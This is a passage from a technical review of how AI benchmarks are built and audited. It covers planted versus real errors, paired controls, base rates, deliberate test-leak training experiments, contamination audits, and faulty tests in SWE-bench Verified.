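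On the new set of 100 errors, GPT-5.5 caught 71 with high reasoning effort and 66 with reasoning off. At that sample size, the margin of error around a score of 71 is about nine points either way, so this difference could easily be chance. The commercial service Reviewer3 scored lowest, catching 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so a journal could find more errors by combining several of them.

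All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak removed the paper's statements about preregistration (publishing the study plan in advance) and about reporting all measures and exclusions. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask for them. But a paper without them contains nothing false, and a reviewer could reasonably let it pass, so it is debatable whether a model that does the same has failed.

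With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may point to real faults in the original papers, but nobody checked them. An editor can't tell from the score of 71 how much time the rest would waste.

### Scoring a clinical note together with its twin

Testing a model on pairs of nearly identical texts, one correct and one with an error, can completely change the assessment of that model. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 open-weight models on four sets of clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The largest set comes from MEDEC, where each text is either correct or contains one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment (*MedGuards*, 2026). The two notes in a pair differ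 by one sentence. For example, one might name the right bacterium as the cause of an infection and the other the wrong one. The model reads each note separately and says whether it contains an error.

Researchers often score such tests by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of errors found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flags every note as faulty, without reading any of them, has a recall of 100%. If half the notes are faulty, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. Zhang and Beheshti instead count a pair as correct only if the model flags the faulty note and does not flag the error-free note paired with it, so this program would score zero.

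On the MEDEC notes, the three models with the highest F1 got the fewest pairs right, between 4.5% and 5.9%. Averaged over the four sets, 13 of the 15 models scored below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each note. The table shows five of them. The last column, calculated from the first two, is roughly the share of pairs a model got right minus the share it got exactly backwards.

| Model | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Pairs right | Right minus backwards |
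|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 21 points |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% | 21 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% | 17 points |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% | 6 points |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% | 1 point |

Zhang and Beheshti treat a score below 25% as a failure to tell faulty notes from correct ones, which is too harsh for some models. Random guessing gets both notes right in 25% of pairs, but it also gets both wrong in 25%, so its net score is zero. A model will usually give two nearly identical notes the same verdict, which leaves few pairs of either kind. MedGemma 27B got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs, but it got both wrong in only about 6%. It has some ability to detect errors, though far too little for a hospital to rely on, while Gemma 3-4B has almost none despite its high F1.

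Even when a model called both notes in a MEDEC pair faulty, the evidence it cited for the faulty note included the sentence containing the error 69% of the time on average. That sentence may have stood out because it contained the diagnosis, so this is weak evidence that the models suspected the actual mistake.

These were small or medium-sized models, and none is recent. GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model in the study, got 42.3% of the MEDEC pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model.

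Controls are just as important when the errors are natural. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) had language models judge 104 faulty database queries and 33 sound ones. With a basic prompt, two models would have looked nearly perfect on the faulty queries alone, catching 103 and 104 of them, but they also rejected 29 and 32 of the sound ones. A checklist reduced one model's false rejections from 29 to 4, but that model then caught only 48 faulty queries.

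### Prompts that give away the number of errors

Telling a model how many errors to find can distort its score. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) shows this with ErrorBench, a set of 123 four-sentence passages with three to seven errors each. The errors are natural ones that annotators had already marked in essays, but the problem applies equally to planted errors. Yang tested six models on every passage with five different prompts.

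One of Yang's two measures, the count score, compares only the number of errors a model reports with the true number. A model that reports four errors in a passage with four gets full marks, even if none of the errors it reports is real. The other, the edit score, checks whether the model's edits match those of human annotators. On 83 of the passages, Yang compared a prompt that didn't give the number of errors with one that did. Giving the number raised the count score by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the edit score by only 0.04.

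False error counts in the prompt also changed how many errors some models reported. Yang told the models that a passage had either two fewer or two more errors than it really did. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors on average when given the higher number, which was four above the lower one. The two Gemini models hardly changed their counts, but they reported too few errors with every prompt.

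One passage had four errors, and GPT-4o found one of them when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it repeated that correction and added five false ones, including four for spaces that were not there. Yang recommends leaving the number out of the prompt and scoring whether the model locates the errors, as well as how many it reports.

### What happens when errors are rare

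Planted sets contain far more errors than most real documents. This makes a checker's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. If π is the prevalence (the share of cases that contain an error), s the share of errors the checker finds and f the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a checker finds 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean cases. The table shows what it would do with 10,000 documents.

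| Prevalence | Errors found | Clean documents flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. At 1% prevalence, a person would read 12 flagged documents for each error found, compared with about 100 without the checker, so it may still be worth using. But anyone who expected nine out of ten flagged documents to contain errors would be badly misled. For even half of them to contain errors at this prevalence, the checker could flag no more than about 0.9% of clean documents.

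Nusrat calculated how often an alarm would be right for 12 models that checked a colleague's result in medical physics. Half of the results in the test were wrong. If only 1% were wrong in practice and the models performed the same, at most 9% of the alarms from the seven weaker models would be right. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 99.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct results, so about 20% of its alarms would be right. False alarms could also do harm. All 16 from Claude Sonnet 5.5 came with a wrong replacement for a correct number.

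GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results. The formula then gives 100% as the share of alarms that are right, but 150 clean cases are too few to establish such a low false-alarm rate. The true rate could be as high as 2.4%, and then as few as 28% of the alarms might be right. Showing with 95% confidence that a checker's false-alarm rate is below 0.9% would take about 330 clean cases with no alarms. A test meant for work where errors are rare therefore needs many more clean cases than faulty ones.

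The formula assumes that the model behaves the same way however many errors there are. Kai and colleagues found that models made more needless changes to cleaner text. With one search-assisted method, GLM-4.7 made about 0.2 wrong or inexact edits per 100 characters in paragraphs that mixed language and factual errors, but 0.43 in error-free paragraphs, or about two in an average paragraph. The models' explanations for such changes often described the new wording as more formal or more standard. Precision on real documents could therefore be even lower than the formula predicts from a test set full of errors.

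### How planted errors differ from real ones

A checker may also find planted errors more easily than real ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested both kinds of error in one system. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and GPT-5.1 writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, to answer it. A set of checks then determines whether the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it.

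Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. Fixed programs, also called deterministic checks, were responsible for four kinds. These were a table that does not exist, a link between columns that do not match, a placeholder such as −1 used as a real value, and a number that appears nowhere in the results. The system withheld all 240 of these answers. Checks by a language model were responsible for the other four:

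| Planted error | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Wrong time period | 90% |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75% |
| Reversed order or comparison | 75% |
| Part of the answer missing | 70% |

GPT-5.1 had also given 410 wrong answers of its own to the benchmark's questions. The system withheld only 43.7% of them.

Even that figure overstates how well the system detects real errors, because it also withheld 35.7% of GPT-5.1's correct answers. It withheld answers with real errors only eight percentage points more often than correct ones, and about six points more often on Spider, a second benchmark. The results for planted errors are also inflated, because the system had already withheld a third or more of those answers before the errors were planted. But of the answers it had originally let through, it withheld 70% to 91% once they contained one of the four kinds of error checked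 by a language model, so it was much better at stopping planted errors than real ones.

The gap arises because Venkat and Anjali planted the kinds of errors that are on the system's own checklist. A program that looks for nonexistent tables will find every one, but many real mistakes are valid queries that answer the wrong question. In their illustrative example, someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts the rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The right answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's code. The table exists and the query counts the matching rows correctly, so no item on the checklist applies.

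The size of the gap is uncertain because another model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali repeated the labeling with a rebuilt version of the procedure, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the same answers rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with all the labels, but ten answers are too few to show whether the labels are reliable overall.

Other comparisons between fixed programs and language models have the same limitation. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a fixed program found all 553 errors planted in the recorded evidence for research claims, while two language-model judges found 342 and 319. This is good evidence that the program catches those errors, but it doesn't show how many other kinds there are. The grader in *DatalogBench* (2026), which runs database programs to check whether they give the right results, caught 1,440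 of 1,521 deliberately broken programs. Those programs were made using only three kinds of change, so the paper warns that the grader might still accept programs that are wrong in other ways.

Planted errors can look realistic and still not be equivalent to real ones. Kai and colleagues asked two people to judge whether 200 planted and 200 real errors looked natural. Each judged 71.5% of the planted errors natural, compared with 89.5% and 79.5% of the real ones. The planted errors were fairly convincing, but that is weak evidence that they are as hard to find as real ones.

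Test builders can collect a sample of real errors and report results on both real and planted errors, as Venkat and Anjali recommend. They can also publish a separate score for each type of error, so that users can weight the scores by how often they expect each type. The weights matter because a different mix of errors can reverse a ranking.

The right weights are often unknown. Litvak suggests estimating them from the planted test. If systems catch 10% of planted errors of some type and find five such errors in real papers, those papers may contain about 50. The estimate would be wrong if the five included false alarms or if real errors were harder to find than planted ones. It also fails for any type that no system catches, such as the seven omissions in Litvak's test.

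### Clues that insertion leaves behind

A model can sometimes recognize an altered item without understanding the mistake. Nusrat's faulty worksheets are often shorter than the correct ones. If the planted error is a missing correction for distance, for example, the worksheet also lacks the step that calculates the correction. A model trained on similar worksheets could learn that a short one is probably wrong.

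A model may also be able to detect some errors from their size alone. In Nusrat's test, 85% of the planted errors changed the final result by at least 5%, and 55% changed it by more than 20%. To measure how much this helps, Nusrat used a simple program that does no calculation and flags any result outside the usual range for that kind of problem. It caught 37% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct results. A model's score is evidence that it can check the physics only if it does much better than this program.

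Nusrat also gave the models a second version of each case that showed the colleague's final result without the working, which removed any clues in the worksheet's length or layout. The five strongest models still caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct results, so their high scores do not depend on such clues. Their scores may still be partly due to the size of the errors.

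In a smaller test, Nusrat planted the same error in 20 cases. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source, and each case left out the correction for this, which would give the patient 3% to 6.5% too much radiation. Claude Opus 5.5 made the correction in all 20 of its own calculations and caught all 20 faulty worksheets. When it was given only the final results, it accepted six of the 20 wrong ones. The worksheets may have helped because a step was missing from them or because they showed the formula, and the test can't separate these explanations.

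The clue did not help every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b each accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 faulty worksheets, even though the step was missing from all of them. GPT-6 Luna had made the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, so a model that can do a calculation may still miss a mistake in someone else's.

For the next version, Nusrat plans to vary the length and layout of the correct worksheets so that an omission no longer stands out. Test builders who use a language model to insert errors could have the same model make a harmless edit of similar length to each correct twin, so that both versions contain some of the model's writing. They could also use the audit proposed for GSM1k to check whether a simple program can tell items with planted errors from their twins by length and number of steps alone.

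Real mistakes that someone later corrected avoid the problem of artificial insertion, and each can be paired with its corrected version. SWE-bench consists of such pairs, taken from the records of software projects. But these pairs include only mistakes that somebody noticed, which may be easier to find than the rest.

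## Experiments that leak test questions into training on purpose

To measure how leaked test questions affect scores, researchers can train otherwise identical models with and without chosen benchmark items in their training data. Models from different companies differ in size, training data and method, so a gap between their scores has many possible causes. A leak experiment holds everything but the leaked items constant, so a gap too large to be chance must come from those items.

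### How a leak experiment works

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Most of this training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Test questions can leak into the training data at either stage.

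The experimenter first has to remove test examples that leaked into the training data by accident. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, dropped about 10% of their test examples because the public training text already contained them. The experimenter then randomly divides the remaining examples into groups, keeps one group out of the training data, and adds the others a set number of times. Random assignment makes the groups equally hard apart from chance. Scale AI could only approximate equal difficulty when it wrote GSM1k to match GSM8K.

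The simplest way to measure the effect is to compare the same model's performance on leaked and unleaked items. Another way, which takes more compute, is to train an otherwise identical model without the leaked items and compare the two models on the same items. This also shows whether leaking some items improves a model's performance on the rest, for example by giving it practice at the format.

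The gain on leaked items is larger than the gain in the headline score if only part of the benchmark leaked. Suppose a model truly solves 60% of a benchmark's items and has memorized a random fifth of them. It passes all the memorized items and 60% of the others:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

The model scores 40 points higher on the leaked items than on the rest, but its overall score is only 8 points too high. That is enough to put it ahead of an uncontaminated model that solves 65% of the items. Memorizing any share of the items above one eighth would also put it ahead.

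### Copies, model size and amount of text

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted others at random places, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicate questions, since leaking one would have helped a model answer the other.

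The table shows the accuracy of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | Never leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
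| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of each leaked question raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. With 12 copies, the smallest model did better on leaked questions than the largest did on unleaked ones, although it has about a thirteenth as many parameters.

Training on more text shrinks the gain from leaked questions. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the gain was too small to detect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with the same benchmark questions, as one of several studies within a single pretraining run. It also finds that the gain grows with the number of copies.

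In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one on contaminated data, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and 100 billion or 500 billion training tokens. They inserted test items up to 256 times, along with other texts such as book passages and biographies. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training set, yet a single copy of a test item was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. The larger models memorized more from the same number of copies, and models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion.

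Memorizing the leaked items did not teach the models the tasks. On most benchmarks, the contaminated models did no better on unleaked items than otherwise identical models trained without the leaked items. On WinoGrande, which asks the model to fill a blank in a sentence, they did worse. Many WinoGrande sentences have a partner that differs by a word or two and has the opposite answer. The contaminated models did worse on the partners of leaked sentences than on unrelated sentences, presumably because they had learned to associate the wording with the leaked answer.

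Kocyigit and colleagues studied machine translation by saving a clean model at several points in its training and continuing from those points with leaked test items added. This required less than half the compute of training every model from scratch. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match a human one. Leaking the 2023 test set of a yearly translation contest raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on that set by up to 30 points and a 1-billion-parameter model's score by about 9.

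Good translations are also useful training data, so the contaminated models could have become better translators overall. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the contest's 2024 test set, which they had not leaked. The average gain was up to 26 points larger on the leaked set than on the 2024 set. Leaking only the original sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect. For Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training text, scores stayed below 2 even with 100 leaked copies. A model apparently needs some ability in a language to benefit from a leak. Each condition had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

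Small models need many more copies of a test in their training data to write out a memorized solution than to pick a memorized multiple-choice option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies barely changed the number of problems solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

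The length of the answers probably explains the difference. To pass a multiple-choice item, a model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. A written solution may take hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token can ruin it. If a model had a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly, it would complete a 50-token solution 61% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Errors become more common at higher temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies fell by a factor of about 40.

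Changing the wording or the numbers of the problems eliminated the gains, and no model solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems. But these models could solve almost none of the problems without a leak. A model that already solves half of them might need to remember only one key step, which could still help after the wording changes.

Even one copy raised the probability the models assigned to the solutions' text, but it did not help them solve the problems. The likelihood analysis that Scale AI used for GSM1k can therefore detect leaks too small to affect a score.

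### Timing and forgetting

Later training can erase the effect of a leak. Bordt and colleagues inserted the test questions early in a long training run of their smallest model, then continued training on text without them. After five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of further training text, even questions that the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to depend on new text.

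They also leaked four benchmarks into a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain, and only two of the benchmarks still showed an effect, of about 2 points each.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step that slightly shrinks a model's parameters at every update. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, and λ is the weight-decay setting, the share of an update's direct contribution that is left after T further steps is:

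(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In practice the learning rate changes during training, so the calculation multiplies together a separate factor for each step. The smallest model forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a cautious estimate for larger models. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Both figures extrapolate a long way from a model with 124 million parameters. Early data can also have a lasting indirect effect by influencing what the model learns later.

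The studies disagree about when in training a leak has the largest effect. Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues both found the largest lasting effect when copies were spread evenly through training. The smaller Hubble models showed stronger memorization of items inserted only in the last quarter of training than of evenly spread items, and no memorization of items inserted only in the first quarter. The results may differ because the Hubble insertions continued to the end of training, whereas Kocyigit and colleagues inserted their late items at the 90% mark and then kept training.

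Little training usually follows fine-tuning, so a model has little time to forget test questions leaked at that stage. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of all six benchmarks averaged 53.3%. The contaminated version had fewer examples in total, so extra training cannot explain its lead. A version fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, but the contaminated version still beat it on two of the benchmarks.

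### Why filters miss reworded questions

Developers usually look for leaks by searching the training data for word sequences that also occur in test items. Kocyigit and colleagues searched for matching runs of eight tokens and discarded a test example if its longest match covered more than 70% of the text.

Searching for shared runs of words works poorly on reworded questions. The GSM8K problem about Natalia could appear in training data as "Natalia's April clip sales came to 48, one per friend, and her May sales to half that." This version shares no run of eight words with the original, but it has the same numbers, steps and answer.

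In 2023, Yang, Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions and raised its score by more than 20 points. Bordt and colleagues cite this result.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model, for test items reworded with the same content. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such duplicates. This raised scores on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the gain could match or exceed that from exact copies. Training on items that were similar only in topic had no such effect.

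That result is a problem for experiments that compare only leaked and unleaked items. If a leak also raises scores on the unleaked items, the gap between the two understates the inflation. Comparison with a clean twin would show the full inflation.

In the Hubble experiments, models pretrained on paraphrased MMLU questions still failed to answer those questions, although they could recall personal details from paraphrased biographies. The stage of training may explain why this result differed from Olmo 3's. The Hubble models were also much less capable, and may have been unable to apply what they had read to a multiple-choice question.

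Some developers now compare training data with test questions by meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items by matching word sequences, retrieving near-duplicates and assessing whether the tasks mean the same thing. This is manageable with about five million possible pairs, but checking trillions of tokens of pretraining text as thoroughly would take far more work.

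### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, disclosed that they had mistakenly trained it on reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). The questions included GPQA's widely used Diamond subset.

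The team had meant to add reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, and its program selected data by label. GPQA has no training portion, but its whole test set is on Hugging Face under the default label, "train". The program therefore added the test questions to the training data, in English and in machine-translated German. The same mistake affected three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA.

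The developers noticed nothing unusual during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the phase that included the leaked questions. In the same phase, its scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Outsiders discovered the leak by reading the published dataset, which they could not have done if the training data were secret.

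Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, because the team did not train an otherwise identical model without the reworded questions. Nemotron 3 Nano has the same architecture, but it is not a clean comparison because its training data differs in many other ways.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's average without them. They now check each dataset against a list based on its original publication, which would have prevented this mistake. They also screen the training data for word sequences that match test items, but that check could easily miss reworded questions like these.

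### Practicing the task without seeing the items

The rest of the Soofi S practice data came from genuine training portions and broke no rule. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider training on this kind of data acceptable, or at least unavoidable. It still distorts comparisons when one model has had more of this training than another.

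Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance.

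Leaked test questions could also have produced the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Normally, the evaluator scores each option separately and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. In this format, the newer models had no significant lead. When the prompt listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as on MMLU, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models had probably become better at multiple choice. When MMLU's options were scored separately, the newer models' lead fell from 7 points to less than one.

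Unequal practice can also make one family of models look better than another. Qwen 1.5 initially did better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of computing, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal practice, the three families performed about equally well for the same amount of computing. Researchers have since used this method to test whether different benchmarks rank models similarly.

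The adjusted score is more useful to a company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own work. The original score matters more to someone who will use the model as it is for work that resembles the test's format. Equal practice may weaken memorized answers, although it isn't designed to remove them. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems, the models assigned lower probabilities to the leaked solutions.

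### An audit for finished models

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes testing contamination sensitivity, which is how strongly a score responds to cues that resemble leaked material. One copy of a model, the router, reads a question and passes it to a second copy, the worker, which answers without seeing the original. In the control condition, the router passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together.

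Song and colleagues argue that a model should not consistently do better on the damaged questions. If it does, the fragments may be triggering something it memorized in training. They tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. Five models beat their control scores with one noisy router, and ten did with eight. Across all 12 models, nine noisy routers turned 180 wrong answers into right ones and 116 right answers into wrong ones.

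The results for individual models are uncertain. With nine routers, about 25 of each model's 100 answers switched between right and wrong, so the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The audit counts any gain as a violation, so about half of the models would show a violation by chance if the noise had no effect.

The overall improvement is harder to attribute to chance, but it could have causes other than contamination. Nine versions of a question can together supply details that any one of them leaves out. The routers may also work out part of the solution while rewriting. To rule out these explanations, researchers could run the audit on newly written questions, or on the Hubble twins, whose leaked items are known. If the clean twin also did better with nine routers, the gain would not be evidence of a leak.

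### From small models to the leading ones

The largest models in these pretraining experiments have 8 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A larger model memorizes more from each copy of a leaked question, but more training text dilutes the leak. When Bordt and colleagues increased model size and training text together, following the Chinchilla rule, the score gains from the leak stayed large but showed no clear trend. Developers now often use far more text than that rule suggests, which should help models forget leaked questions. Kocyigit and colleagues saw the effect of leaks grow between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but warn that this growth may not continue in larger models.

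A model is less likely to forget leaked questions if they appear late in training or keep recurring. Questions from a popular benchmark may appear on many websites and again in fine-tuning data, so a model might never train for long without them. Some leading models can reproduce fixes from SWE-bench from memory, so even very large training runs do not erase all leaked material.

A leak can hardly raise a strong model's score on an easy benchmark such as GSM8K. But a model that solves only 20% of unseen questions gains 16 points by memorizing a random fifth of the benchmark. Leaks can therefore distort scores most on difficult benchmarks, where the leading models' scores still differ.

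Developers could measure the effect of leaked test questions in their own models by writing a few thousand new questions, adding a random half to the training data, and comparing the model's scores on the two halves. This would not require a second training run, and *Train Once, Answer All* shows that one run can include several such experiments.

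## Audits of questions, graders and test setups

An audit requires only the benchmark, its grader and a record of how models did on it, without the control over training that leak experiments need. Auditors read the items, check the stored answers or tests, and rerun models with different software. They have found faults that raise or lower scores by tens of points.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

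OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by auditing SWE-bench. Three software engineers screened each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI reported that the best open-source agent software scored 33.2% on the cleaned benchmark, up from 16% on the original. Better grading may not explain the whole rise, because removing tasks can also make the remaining set easier.

By early 2026, progress on the cleaned benchmark had slowed. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

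The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In about 49 of them, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests check for behavior that the task description leaves out. The other seven have various other faults.

A task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows the first kind of fault. A user asks for Pylint's diagram tool to show the data types that programmers write into their code. The developer who made this change added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, but the task description never mentions that name. A model could make the tool draw correct diagrams and still fail, because the test file crashes on the missing function before it checks anything.

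The second kind occurs in a task from SymPy, the algebra library. Its function nthroot_mod solves equations in modular arithmetic, which deals only with remainders. The user asks it for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Zero is a solution because 17 divides 289, but the function does not return it. The developers fixed this and two other reported problems in one change. The model is given only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. Models often fixed the missing zero and failed the tests for the other two problems.

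### A ceiling near 84%

If no model could honestly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest honest score on SWE-bench Verified would be:

(500 − 82)/500 = 83.6%

A model that scores 80.9% passes about 404 tasks. If all of these were among the 418 sound tasks, the model would have solved 97% of the sound tasks, and its score would understate its ability on them by about 16 points.

The ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model might pass a few by guessing the right function name. The engineers also did not review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Few of those tasks can have impossible tests, but some may have tests that accept incorrect patches.

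Passing a faulty task is a warning sign, because the model may be relying on information that the description does not contain. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months. In one of them, the tests for Django, a framework for building websites, require a new parameter, edit_only, that the description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and a guess that it was added in Django 4.1 (the correct version) or 4.2.

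GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but a model that had only the description would probably have failed. Faulty tasks therefore lower the scores of models that have not seen the projects' later code, and they can rank a model that has seen it above one that programs better.

### Models that recite the fixes

OpenAI also tested whether models remembered the benchmark. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. It could see the task's description, the human-written fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away in its questions. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI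 published.

All three models recited parts of fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that one fix changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted word for word a comment that the fix had deleted. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash described a fault in Django's username check and wrote the corrected rule.

GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django description and wrote the condition that the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. That placement could reject valid logins, for example on a site where people log in with an email address. GPT-5.2 had clearly seen the fix, but its version would have needed some programming to work.

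This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on fixes from the benchmark, but weak evidence about how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recite.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. The same probe showed fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

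### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to avoid its predecessor's problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage labs from training on the projects. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task, so that models would be told what the hidden tests check, and confirmed that the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

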